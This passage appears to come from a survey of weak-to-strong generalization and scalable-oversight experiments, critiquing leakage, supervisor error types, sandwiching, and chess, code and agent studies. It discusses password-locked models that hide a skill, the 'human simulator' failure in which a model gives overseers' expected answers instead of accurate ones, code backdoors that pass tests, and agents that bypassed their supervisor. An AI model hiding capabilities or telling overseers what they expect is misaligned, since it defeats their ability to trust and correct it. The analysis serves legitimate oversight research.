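*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* presents pretraining as essential, which seems to contradict these results. The apparent conflict comes mostly from the target it studies. In its theoretical model, the correct label depends on one hidden direction in the data, and the dependence has no linear or quadratic trend that training could follow from far away. With 10,000 dimensions, a random starting direction typically has a correlation of only about 0.01 with the target. That is nearly 90° away, too far for even correct labels to help. The paper acknowledges that students without pretraining can succeed under other assumptions.

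Pretraining in this model means finding the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. The proof assumes that this direction lies close to the target. If it does, training on weak labels moves the student closer until the supervisor's bias stops further progress. For three example functions, the proof guarantees this only when the student starts within 0.6° to 6.1° of the target, depending on the function, but in simulations it worked from as far as about 50°. Pretraining shows the student no answers here, so it can help without leakage.

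The paper also tests real language models at many stages of pretraining, using 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The supervisors were Pythia and OLMo models with about 1 billion parameters, and the tasks were judging which replies were more helpful or less harmful. Weak-to-strong training essentially failed for the first 15 versions of Pythia, then improved and levelled off. Those 15 versions cover only about the first 3% of pretraining, because Pythia's developers saved versions more often at the beginning.

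This is good evidence that some pretraining is needed in practice, but it doesn't separate general ability from leakage. With more pretraining, a model develops better features but is also trained on more human discussion of what is helpful or harmful. Weak-to-strong performance correlated closely with how well a linear readout could find the relevant concepts in the model's features, with an R² of about 0.90 in one case. But the students were themselves linear readouts from frozen features, so a close correlation is unsurprising. A better test would compare two models pretrained on equal amounts of text, with discussions of the target removed from one model's data.

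*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) comes closest to formalizing the case where the model has encountered only the underlying concepts. Its strong model starts with information that narrows the target direction to a small region of the input space but doesn't identify the direction itself. If the input has d dimensions and the region has s, the strong model can find the direction with roughly s^{3/2} examples, however large d is. With d = 10,000 and s = 100, that is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner without that information needs on the order of 10,000, whatever method it uses.

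The theorem assumes that nearly all training inputs fall within the right region, that the target has a particular symmetrical form, and that the supervisor has already learned the direction accurately. Under these assumptions, it explains how familiar concepts can make a target easy to learn and how the student can keep its other skills while learning it. The supervisor's errors limit the student's guaranteed accuracy, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the student will outperform its supervisor.

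### Ways to reduce leakage

Experimenters have several options, and they remove different things.

| Remedy | What it removes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Test data newer than the model | Memorized answers | The task may still be familiar |
| Withholding a skill from pretraining | Examples of the task, and perhaps its concepts | Requires training a model from scratch, and may lower the ceiling |
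| Training a model to hide a skill | Easy access by prompting | The skill still came from human examples |
| Using a skill learned by reinforcement learning | Human examples at the level tested | The reward may already have taught the target |

Newer test data take little effort to add and are worth having in almost any experiment. They rule out memorized answers, provided that the new questions aren't old ones reworded. But the strong model may still have learned the task itself in pretraining. For example, it may have learned to answer school science questions without having seen the ones in the new test.

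Withholding a skill is a more direct test. Developers could remove all discussion of some subject from the pretraining data, train one model on the rest and another on the full data, and run the same weak-to-strong experiment on both. The difference in results would be an estimate of the effect of leakage. Filters miss some material, though, and a thorough filter might leave the strong model unable to do the task at all. Its ceiling would then fall to the supervisor's level, leaving no gap to recover. The comparison works best for a skill that the model can learn from other material.

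A password-locked model doesn't require new pretraining. Developers finetune a strong model to behave like a weak one unless the prompt contains a secret password. They can measure the hidden skill directly by using the password, then test whether the student shows it without the password after training on weak labels. This is useful for studying whether training can elicit a skill that ordinary prompting misses. It does little to fix leakage, because the model still learned the skill from human text in the usual way. The lock may also be shallow, so that a little training of almost any kind removes it, while a superhuman model's latent skills might be hard to elicit for deeper reasons.

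Skills from reinforcement learning come closest to the case Burns and colleagues have in mind. A model that learns a board game by playing against itself can reach a level nobody has described in writing. But the reward for winning also teaches it to choose strong moves, so a supervisor who labels strong moves adds little information about the target. A better test would have the supervisor label something the reward didn't cover, such as whether a written claim about a position is true. The model would have the knowledge needed to judge the claim, but neither people's examples nor the reward would have taught it to report that knowledge.

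Text used to train the student after pretraining needs the same care. Burns and colleagues suggest collecting replies only from weaker models for the extra training on conversations in reward modelling.

### Whether an experiment should have no leakage at all

Removing the task completely from the pretraining data would make the student unlike the models it represents. Burns and colleagues list judgements that people might want from a superhuman model, such as whether a statement is true, whether an action follows the user's instructions, whether it endangers anyone and whether some code contains a backdoor. Future models will have been trained on a great deal of text about honesty, obedience and danger. They will also understand requests in ordinary language, so their overseers can explain what they want as well as label examples. A student trained without any text about these ideas would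 be harder to supervise in this respect than a superhuman model, so its failure would be little evidence about whether people can oversee superhuman models.

The plan in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* depends on this kind of prior knowledge. One example is training a model on questions that people can answer so that it generalizes the concept of truth to questions they can't. The model may have learned the concept from human text, but it can't have learned the answers to the harder questions that way. Likewise, the student in an experiment can already know what truth is, but it shouldn't have read people's answers to questions as hard as those in the test.

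A model that is familiar with a concept also may not extend it correctly. People have written about honesty only in cases they could understand, and a model might have learned "what people would call true" from those cases. Burns and colleagues' plan also assumes that a superhuman model will have a natural version of such concepts that people would endorse if they understood everything the model does. The experiment can't test this assumption if the student has already read human answers to the hard questions, because the version people would endorse and "what people would call true" then give the same answers.

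How strictly to apply the requirement depends on the claim. Showing that a student can outperform its supervisor only requires ruling out memorized answers. Comparing prompting with finetuning requires tasks unfamiliar enough that they don't favour either method. Supporting the claim that human supervision will bring out superhuman skills requires a student that didn't learn its skill from human examples.

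Such a student might be built for weather forecasting. Developers could pretrain a model on ordinary text without weather reports or forecasts, and also on a long record of raw pressure, wind and temperature measurements. The model would learn from the text what a storm is and what it means for a statement to be true, and it might learn from the measurements to predict storms. A weak supervisor could then label statements about the next day's weather as true or false. The strong ceiling would show whether the model had connected the words with the measurements, and without that connection the supervisor would have nothing to elicit.

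## Do the supervisor's errors resemble those humans would make?

The weather experiment could meet all three candidate requirements and still be a poor guide to human oversight. Suppose a small model and a group of people both label statements about the next day's weather with 70% accuracy. The small model's mistakes follow no pattern, while the people nearly always miss storms that build out of a clear sky. A student might learn to forecast well from the small model's labels, but learn from the people's labels that a clear sky means no storm.

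For yes/no tasks, the effect is easy to calculate. If s is the supervisor's accuracy, k is the share of its correct labels that the student agrees with, and c is the share of its wrong labels that the student copies, then

$$\text{student's accuracy} = s\,k + (1-s)(1-c)$$

If s = 0.70 and k = 0.95, a student that copies a fifth of the wrong labels gets 90.5% of the questions right, while one that copies nine tenths of them gets 69.5%, slightly less than its supervisor. Matching a small model to people on accuracy alone fixes s but not c. Li and Cai give a similar example for their linear students, in which supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 can leave the student with an error of 3 or 6, depending on whether the student can represent the larger part of the supervisor's errors.

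### Imitation saliency

Burns and colleagues use the term imitation saliency for how readily a strong model can represent and predict what its supervisor would say, including the supervisor's errors. A future model will have been trained on a great deal of human writing, including its misconceptions, so it will probably be very good at predicting people's answers. If people then train it on their own labels, predicting what a person would say will match those labels better than giving the true answer, because the labels include people's mistakes. The model could end up giving the answer its overseers would give, even where it could give a more accurate one. Alignment researchers call this failure the human simulator.

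The GPT-4 models in the original experiment had no comparable training in what a much smaller model would say, but they still copied some of its errors. In many cases, students agreed with their supervisor noticeably more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must have copied at least a third of the wrong labels.

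However, larger students copied fewer of these errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them and training rewarded copying them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited finetuning data. This trend helps the experiment's results, but it could reverse with human supervisors, since a more capable model will probably predict people better.

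Oh and colleagues describe earlier theoretical work in which weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the strong student can't fit the weak supervisor's mistakes. A student that treats similar cases alike can't copy an isolated mistake without also getting neighbouring cases wrong, where the supervisor was right. When the supervisor is wrong about a whole class of similar cases, like the storms from a clear sky, the student has no such reason to reject the mistake.

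Human errors could be easier for a student to correct than a small model's in one respect. Even without imitating its supervisor, a student may get a question wrong because both have the same blind spot. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors are becoming more alike as models become more capable. If people's blind spots differ more from the student's, the student will more often know the right answer when people are wrong. A small model may therefore be too favourable a stand-in for a human supervisor because its errors are hard to predict, and too harsh a one because the student shares them. Accuracy alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

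### Same accuracy, different mistakes

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues varied the kind of error while holding the supervisor's accuracy fixed. In their first setup, the supervisors and students were linear classifiers that used a model's internal features to answer school science questions from SciQ. The supervisors could use only some of the features, while the students could use those and more, so a student could reproduce its supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones. The supervisors learned from 10,000 questions and labelled another 13,000. Students trained on these labels improved very little on their supervisors.

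The researchers then flipped enough of the correct labels at random to match each supervisor's accuracy. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels themselves. Each flip is independent of the others, so the errors average out.

In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The students ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, because they removed the noise but kept the systematic errors. If the same held for people, a labeller who is right 80% of the time when paying attention and 70% when tired could train a student to about 80% accuracy, but no higher.

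For the full language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared the small model's own labels with five artificial sets that had the same error rate:

| Labels the researchers flipped | A human labeller with similar errors |
|---|---|
| Random ones | Someone who makes careless slips |
| Those on the longest questions | Someone who runs out of time |
| Those on the shortest questions | Someone who skims whatever looks simple |
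| Those the ceiling model was least sure of | Someone who fails on the hard cases |
| Those the ceiling model was most confidently right about | Someone who is wrong where the model is surest |

Each set only loosely resembles its human counterpart, but the results varied widely between sets. Students often kept improving throughout training when labels were flipped at random, whereas with the small model's errors they often improved at first and then began to learn the errors. They overfitted much faster when the errors fell on the longest questions, a very easy rule to learn. Burns and colleagues warn that random noise makes generalization look good but is very unlike human error. Results from a paper that simulates a weak supervisor by corrupting correct labels at random are therefore probably too optimistic.

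Their most extreme test made imitation trivial. They added a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's opinion, "correct" or "incorrect", and asked what the student thought. The average PGR was:

| | Original prompts | Supervisor's label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | About 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 |

A future model would have to infer its overseer's view, while these students only had to read it, so the collapse is probably worse than any that human labels would cause. But it shows that the confidence loss, which rewards a student for keeping to its own predictions, gives little protection when the supervisor's view is this easy to find. The loss's advantage over plain finetuning shrank from about 0.6 to 0.044, which is smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.108 on its score. The kind of error can therefore also affect how methods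 compare.

Errors also become systematic when a supervisor learns a shortcut. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) gives the example of telling cows from camels. Most cows in the pictures stand in pastures and most camels in deserts, so a weak supervisor may rely on the background and mislabel the exceptions. The supervisor learns from data in which a share η_ℓ of the pictures are exceptions, then labels data in which the share is η_u.

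In the theoretical model, the student always outperforms its supervisor if the two shares, η_u and η_ℓ, are equal and there are enough weak labels. If the shares differ, the student may fail to outperform it even with unlimited labels, and its gain tends to shrink as (η_u − η_ℓ)² grows. Doubling the difference from 10 to 20 percentage points quadruples this term. Experiments on image benchmarks supported the theory.

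When an experiment splits one benchmark at random, then trains the supervisor on one half and has it label the other, the two halves contain nearly equal shares of unusual cases. Human supervisors, however, will have learned from ordinary cases and may have to judge many unusual ones. Liu and colleagues improve the results by retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about, which presumably works only if its answers on those examples are mostly right.

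### Test data with other prominent patterns

A supervisor's bias is more dangerous if it follows a feature that is already prominent to the student, such as political leaning in the tests by Canavan and colleagues. The harm in those tests depended on how prominent the competing feature was. In the maths problems, extra punctuation in one of the solutions changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 percentage points and a change of tense changed it by less than 2, but the character's remark lowered it far more.

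Canavan and colleagues also tested unbalanced training sets, which are likely wherever people look for rare misbehaviour. Each example was a sequence of ten computer commands, either safe or part of an attempt to run malicious software. The training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing would give 0.5.

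When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, the only method to score above 0.75 was a linear readout trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, so the balance of the command data couldn't affect it. It scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B version. The effect of imbalance was less predictable on maths problems. Two methods that search a model's internal activity did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but significantly worse when every one was right.

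The third difficulty was questions without an objective answer. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and middling scores to the opinions. They measured this with

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

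Here G is the set of scores for maths, P is the set for politics, and the μ terms are their averages. If the two sets have the same average and spread, the result is 50%. If the averages match but the variance is 4 for maths and 0.25 for politics, the result is 94%, because the method gives widely spread scores only for maths. Every method without correct labels for the task stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the maths solutions well. One came to classify all politically liberal answers as correct, according to the summary by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

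Combining several predictors, or adding labels from an easy task to a method that otherwise uses no labels, helped in some cases but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues didn't test the confidence losses used in weak-to-strong training, but they point out that these resemble the techniques they did test. The original confidence loss assumes that answers are evenly split, so it would do badly on the command data. In a batch of 100 sequences with only one malicious sequence, it would push the student to label at least 49 safe sequences as malicious. Researchers could test human-like bias more directly by training a student to judge the accuracy of political statements, using labels whose errors follow political leaning.

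### Sandwiching

All of these experiments either simulate the supervisor or use none. Burns and colleagues suggest testing the method with real people, for instance by having third-grade children supervise the strongest models and seeing whether the results are qualitatively similar.

Ajeya Cotra proposed a related design, called sandwiching, in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get the model to do the task reliably, without any help from the experts or their writings. Only at the end do the experts judge how well the non-experts did, which provides the ground truth.

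Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version. People answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter assistant that they knew to be unreliable. One task was MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. The other was QuALITY, which asks questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. People had five minutes, too little time to read the whole story. The researchers used existing answer keys in place of experts.

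| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, which is encouraging. But the study was small, with 100 questions per condition and four people per task. Bowman and colleagues removed a fifth person from each task because these two people scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model. This kept the participants weaker than the model, as the design requires, but made it harder to see cases where the model's help is useless. The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers wouldn't. This seems to have taught them little, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7%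 on average between the first and second halves.

Nobody trained a model on the participants' answers, so this was a test of assisted oversight, not generalization. It is still useful evidence about how people err. Participants sometimes accepted false claims because the model made them sound confident and plausible. On MMLU, the model's help raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%, more than it raised their accuracy. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

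The model under supervision partly causes these errors by persuading its supervisor. A small model that labels questions by itself can't make them, because it sees no arguments from the student. Experimenters could reproduce them by letting the student argue for an answer before the supervisor labels it. The student may learn these errors especially easily, since its own arguments produced them.

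*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) is newer and closer to current practice but relies less on people. In it, non-expert users guided models such as GPT-5 in writing the requirements for a website. The system breaks the job into small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options, or answer "don't know". It then uses each preference in later questions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the resulting document met 55.4% of the user's requirements, compared with 35.9% after ordinary conversation. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because Gemini's own command-line tool met 46.4% without asking the user anything.

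The main results, on 37 cases, come from simulated users. Zhou and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1, a capable reasoning model, the full list of requirements and instructed it to behave like a non-expert. They checked the simulation against real interactions and also ran tests with people, but the simulated user's mistakes are still a language model's imitation of a non-expert's mistakes. They could be more regular than real ones and easier for another language model to predict.

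### People who label for a more capable model

Wen and colleagues include a small test of direct human supervision in their study of ICM, a method in which a model labels its own training data. Each test pair had one blog post by a man and one by a woman, and the task was to pick the man's. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time on 100 pairs. With ICM, the model was right about 80% of the time, nearly the same as with correct labels.

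The annotators also labelled 48 pairs for use as examples in the model's prompt, and the model did much worse with these than with ICM's labels. The human labels were right only 53.8% of the time, which is close to guessing. By the calculation used earlier for film reviews, 48 independent labels of that accuracy favour the right concept over its opposite by odds of only 1.7 to 1, compared with about 49 to 1 at 60% accuracy. The poor result may therefore have little to do with the kind of mistakes people make, even though it looks like a failure of human supervision to draw out a superhuman ability. A comparison with random errors at the same accuracy would help to show whether the kind of mistakes mattered or only their number. Wen and colleagues ran this comparison for ICM's labels on other tasks.

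They also compared ICM with human labels on Alpaca, where the task was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies. Measured against the majority vote of four people, training on one person's label for each pair gave 65.5% accuracy, and ICM gave 68.0%. This comparison can show that a student does better with its own labels than with those of individual annotators, but not that it has overcome a mistake most people share, because the majority vote would contain the same mistake.

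Human and model labels can also differ in ways that an error count doesn't measure. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares TikTok hate-speech detectors trained on human labels with ones trained on language models' labels. Detectors trained on one GPT-based annotator's labels made about 2.15 false alarms for every miss, close to the 2.13 with human labels. But they made 11% to 30% of their errors with more than 90% confidence, compared with 2% to 14% for detectors trained on human labels. If this carried over to weak-to-strong training, methods that trust a student's confident answers might work better with human supervisors than tests with model supervisors suggest. The study isn't a weak-to-strong experiment, though, and covers only one kind of judgement.

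On some tasks, human labels may contain hardly any signal. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), annotators read a model's reasoning and predicted whether its final answer would be safe. Half of them received labelled examples to learn from, but most of that group found the examples of little use. One spent over an hour on them without finding a consistent strategy. Annotators also found the work exhausting, so their accuracy might well change over a long session, whereas a finetuned small model's predictions don't depend on how many examples it has already labelled.

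### A test in mathematics

Models now surpass specialists in parts of mathematics, so the people in such a test no longer have to be novices. Proof-checking software can supply the ground truth, because it verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Researchers could collect new statements whose proof or disproof the software has verified. Mathematicians would read a model's informal argument about each statement and judge whether it is true or false. The student would train on the mathematicians' judgements, and the researchers would reserve the software's results for scoring.

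The researchers could train two more copies of the student, one on a small model's labels and one on correct labels with random flips, with both sets matched to the mathematicians' accuracy. If the student did much worse with the mathematicians' labels than with the small model's, the small model would be too easy a substitute for people on this task. The researchers could also check whether the student repeated particular human mistakes, such as accepting an elegant argument with a gap in it.

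Success would be harder to interpret because, as with the board game, reinforcement learning on checked proofs may already have taught the model the target. The test would therefore need a no-supervisor baseline. Proof-checking software also confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to judge whether that statement captures the question they meant to ask, and the software can't score their mistakes in that judgment.

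Mathematicians also agree unusually well on what counts as correct, and they rarely have a personal stake in whether a statement is true. People who judge whether advice is good or a reply is honest may favour answers that flatter them or suit their politics. A student could avoid copying mathematicians' errors and still learn these biases when trained on such people's judgments.

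## The tests applied to chess, code and other outputs that can be checked

On a yes/no question, a student that rejects a wrong label gives the right answer. When it has to write a chess move, a program or a worked solution, it can reject its supervisor's answer and still be wrong. The formula for its accuracy therefore becomes

$$\text{student's accuracy} = s\,k + (1-s)\,g$$

where s is the supervisor's accuracy and k is the share of its correct answers that the student also gives, as before. The new term g is the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student replaces with a correct answer. Suppose s = 0.60, k = 0.95 and the student copies a fifth of the mistakes. On yes/no questions g is then 0.80, and the student gets 89% right. In chess, many of the moves it plays instead will be wrong too. If g is 0.30, it gets 69% right.

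Chess, code and similar tasks are easy to score because a chess engine, a set of tests or an answer key can check the result. But researchers can also use these checks during training, and if they do, the supervisor is no longer the only source of information about the target.

### Chess puzzles

Burns and colleagues took their puzzles from the chess site lichess.org. The prompt lists the moves of a game up to the puzzle position, and the model writes the next move. The supervisor is trained on the correct moves for 50,000 puzzles, then generates its most likely move for each of another 50,000. The student trains on those moves, and the researchers test it on 5,000 further puzzles. The ceiling is the student model finetuned on correct moves instead, and the no-supervisor baseline is the same model prompted with the game so far.

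PGR was close to zero with the weakest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size. For any given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap. They also agreed with their supervisors less often, although lower agreement had accompanied higher PGR on the language benchmarks. The new formula suggests that the results may differ because the larger students dropped the supervisor's bad moves without finding the good ones.

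Weak-to-strong training worked better when the supervisor and student were closer in size, so Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping, which trains the final student through a chain of intermediate models. The weakest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labels 50,000 new puzzles for the next, and so on. Each chain had two intermediate models. Bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the largest students, whose accuracy kept rising with size instead of levelling off as it had under direct training.

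Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of puzzles, the next three models in the chain have ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%, and each step recovers 40% of its gap. The students then reach 28%, 40.8% and 56.5%. The PGR for the whole chain is 36.5/60, or 0.61, while a direct jump with a PGR of 0.05 would reach only 23%. Assuming 40% at every step may be too optimistic, because each intermediate model falls short of its own ceiling, so the gap grows from 20 points at the first step to 39 at the last.

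Bootstrapping passes the test for target information because every label in the chain derives from the weakest supervisor and no correct moves are added. It models a plan in which people supervise a slightly superhuman model, which then supervises a more capable one. However, in preliminary tests it brought only small improvements on the language benchmarks and none in reward modelling. PGR on those tasks didn't fall as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so there was little to gain from smaller steps.

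The chess puzzles meet that requirement less well. A model trained on chess games already tends to play a sensible move when prompted with a list of moves, which helps explain why the prompted model beat some of the students trained by very weak supervisors. The supervisor could usefully narrow the target to the best move in the position, since the games in pretraining show the moves people actually played.

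The chess games in the pretraining data were by players with Elo ratings of 1800 or higher, well above a casual player's level. With that much leakage, the chess results are better evidence that weak supervision scales poorly than that it works. It is unknown whether the students would find human teachers' mistakes easier or harder to copy than weak models' mistakes.

### Puzzles with filtered labels

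*Trust Functions* (2026) repeats the puzzle experiment with open models and adds a filter, called a trust function. The researchers train the filter on puzzles with known solutions to rate how far the supervisor's moves can be trusted. They then apply it to other puzzles and train the student only on the supervisor's highest-rated moves.

The supervisors were poor. Qwen3-0.6B scored 6.9%, so a student trained on all of its moves would learn from mostly wrong ones. Qwen3 students finetuned on correct moves scored between 14.9% and 39.9%, depending on their size. With the filter, students in four of the eight pairings did significantly better than the same models trained on correct moves, and students in a fifth nearly matched them. The OLMo2 students generally improved less. Their supervisor scored 28.5%, and they scored between 37.7% and 54.5% when finetuned on correct moves.

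The student clearly has room to outperform its supervisor, but it also gets information about the target from the correct solutions used to train the filter. The question then becomes how far a checked sample can make up for bad labels. Answering it would also require training a student directly on the checked puzzles to see whether it does as well.

The checked puzzles also come from the same collection as the rest. People overseeing superhuman work could mostly verify only the easier cases, and a filter trained on easy puzzles might accept the wrong moves on hard ones. The claim of near-lossless generalization therefore holds for overseers who can check a representative sample.

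### A model trained on weak players' games

In *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the supervisors are human chess players. The researchers trained three small language models, each with 50 million parameters, on games from lichess.org. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The models started from random weights and saw only the moves and result of each game, without ratings or rules.

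The researchers measured each model's strength by having it play 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a chess engine. The models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, so they played better than anyone they had learned from. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

The gain depends on temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among possible outputs. If the model gives a move the probability p, then at temperature τ it plays that move with a probability proportional to

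$$p^{1/\tau}$$

At temperature τ = 1, the model plays each move with the probability it learned in training. Suppose it gives a good move a probability of 50% and two blunders 30% and 20%. At τ = 0.5, squaring and rescaling these probabilities raises the good move to 66%. At τ = 0.001, the setting that produced the ratings of about 1500, the model almost always plays the good move. Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal imitator can't beat the best of its sources at τ = 1, because its score is then the average of theirs. At low temperatures, it in effect takes a majority vote among the players.

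Voting helps when different players make different mistakes. For the model limited to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 increased the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points in the average position, but it rose by more than 5 points in some, and a few such positions can decide a game.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that a player rated 1500 differs from one rated 2000 in more than random slips. In line with this, they found less variety in the moves of the dataset that included stronger players. Another possible explanation is that a network this small can't play much above 1500 whatever games it learns from. Training the same network on strong players' games would show how well it can play.

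Apart from that, the study meets the requirements very well. The model learns good play only from the players' moves, it has no pretraining that could leak other knowledge, and the mistakes it learns from were made by real people. The study supports its claim that a model can outperform every person it imitates.

Averaging out errors is a reasonable model of the part of oversight where many people judge the same kind of case and make different mistakes, but a poor model of overseeing a system that knows more than all of them. The student here has no knowledge of its own, so it can only find moves that a good share of the players would have found. Zhang and colleagues say that their result is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond human experts.

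In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-2 on text by simulated experts about a fictional world. Each expert had only 20% of the facts right, but their errors were independent, and with 100 experts the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Averaging works here because the right answer is usually the most common one. On a typical question, about 20 experts give it, while the other 80 scatter over many wrong answers. If 40 of the 80 shared one misconception, the model would learn that instead. Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often do share misconceptions.

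They describe another way to outperform a group, which is to learn each subject from the people who know it. For two experts, a and b, this requires

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\big] > 0$$

Here r is how well each expert answers a given question, and g is the share of the training answers to that question that each expert wrote. The condition holds if the lawyer and the cryptographer each write mostly about their own field, and fails if they write mostly about each other's. For oversight, this supports letting people label what they understand, but that approach still requires someone who understands each case.

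Voting also can't explain much of the gain in Burns and colleagues' experiment. Their supervisor always outputs its most likely move, so the labels the student sees contain the supervisor's consistent errors but not its random slips.

### Code

In code generation, the problem statement usually describes what the program should do, so the student may learn little from its supervisor's programs beyond a format. These experiments therefore need a no-supervisor baseline, which can be as simple as giving the strong model the same problems.

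Chen and colleagues report gains of up to 4.4 points on code generation over ordinary finetuning, with base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The method, described earlier, trains on correct tokens and has no weak supervisor, so the oversight requirements don't apply to it.

The automated researchers' coding task has a weak supervisor, but its student judges finished programs instead of writing its own. Some agents also bypassed the supervisor by running the programs.

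Tests are even more powerful when the supervisor can try repeatedly. Suppose a weak model has a 10% chance of solving each problem and writes 20 programs for it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

If a supervisor model's programs are wrong nine times out of ten, a researcher who keeps one passing program per problem can still get correct training data for 88% of the problems. The student may learn a lot from these data, but the researcher used the tests to select them. A cleaner experiment would train the student on everything the supervisor wrote, including the failures, and use the tests only for scoring.

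Real overseers would have tests too, but tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to check. A program with a hidden backdoor can pass all of them. People would have to rely on their own weak judgement for the untested behaviour, and an experiment scored only by tests can't measure how well the student learns that behaviour.

### Agents in simulated environments

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* studies tasks that require a series of actions. In simulated environments, its agents shop for a product that matches a description (WebShop), carry out elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld) or do household chores (AlfWorld). In the main experiment, the supervisor is Llama 2 7B and the student is Llama 2 13B.

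1. The researchers finetune the smaller model on expert demonstrations.
2. The smaller model attempts each task several times, and the environment scores every attempt.
3. The researchers merge the attempts into a tree. Attempts that begin with the same actions share a branch until they diverge.
4. The larger model trains on the tree. In one version it learns to prefer, wherever two branches part, the one that led to higher scores. In the other, a search program looks for the best path and the larger model imitates it.

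The search program, Monte Carlo tree search, repeatedly walks down the tree and at each fork picks the branch with the highest value of

$$\frac{r}{n} + \gamma\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}}$$

where r is the total score collected through that branch, n is the number of visits to it and N is the total number of visits. The first term favours branches that have scored well, and the second favours those the program has rarely tried. The constant γ sets the balance.

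The average scores out of 100 were:

| | WebShop | ScienceWorld | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Larger model, expert demonstrations | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| Larger model, also trained on its own scored attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 53.7 |
| Student, preferences from the tree | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Student, tree search | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| "Ceiling" model | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

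With tree search, the PGR is 0.88 on WebShop, 1.08 on ScienceWorld and 0.89 on AlfWorld. If the ceiling were the larger model finetuned on expert demonstrations, which is closer to the original experiment, the values would be 2.51, 1.37 and 1.90.

The student can pass these ceilings because its training uses information that theirs lacked. The "ceiling" model learned to prefer the expert demonstrations to its own attempts, without scores showing which of many attempts worked best. The student's data come from a search guided by those scores. A proper ceiling would apply the same search to the larger model's own attempts. The closest comparison in the table is the larger model trained on its own scored attempts, which the student trained on preferences from the tree beats by only 0.5 to 2.3 points.

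A comparison with Llama 3 8B as the student also suggests that the search matters most. This model scored 59.7 on AlfWorld after training on expert demonstrations. The score rose to 60.4 with random pairing of the weak model's attempts by score, to 61.9 with preferences from the tree, and to 65.7 with tree search.

Environment scores add a lot of information about the target. In WebShop, the target is a purchase that matches the request, and the score measures how well it matches. ScienceWorld also gives credit for each subgoal an agent completes. A human overseer can have comparable information when results are easy to inspect, for example by opening the parcel. To model cases where people can't judge the result, researchers would have to make the supervisor rate its own attempts and use the environment's scores only for the final test.

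The paper doesn't make clear whether people or a stronger model produced the expert demonstrations. If a stronger model did, the supervisor may be passing on that model's competence. It is also unclear whether the student starts from the pretrained model or from the version already finetuned on the demonstrations. If it starts from the finetuned version, the student has seen correct behaviour directly, and the experiment measures an improvement on top of expert supervision.

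The experiment shows that a small model's successes and failures can be useful training data for a larger one when something reliable scores them. But the paper's description of the results as coming from purely weak supervision is overstated.

### Reasoning traces from weaker models

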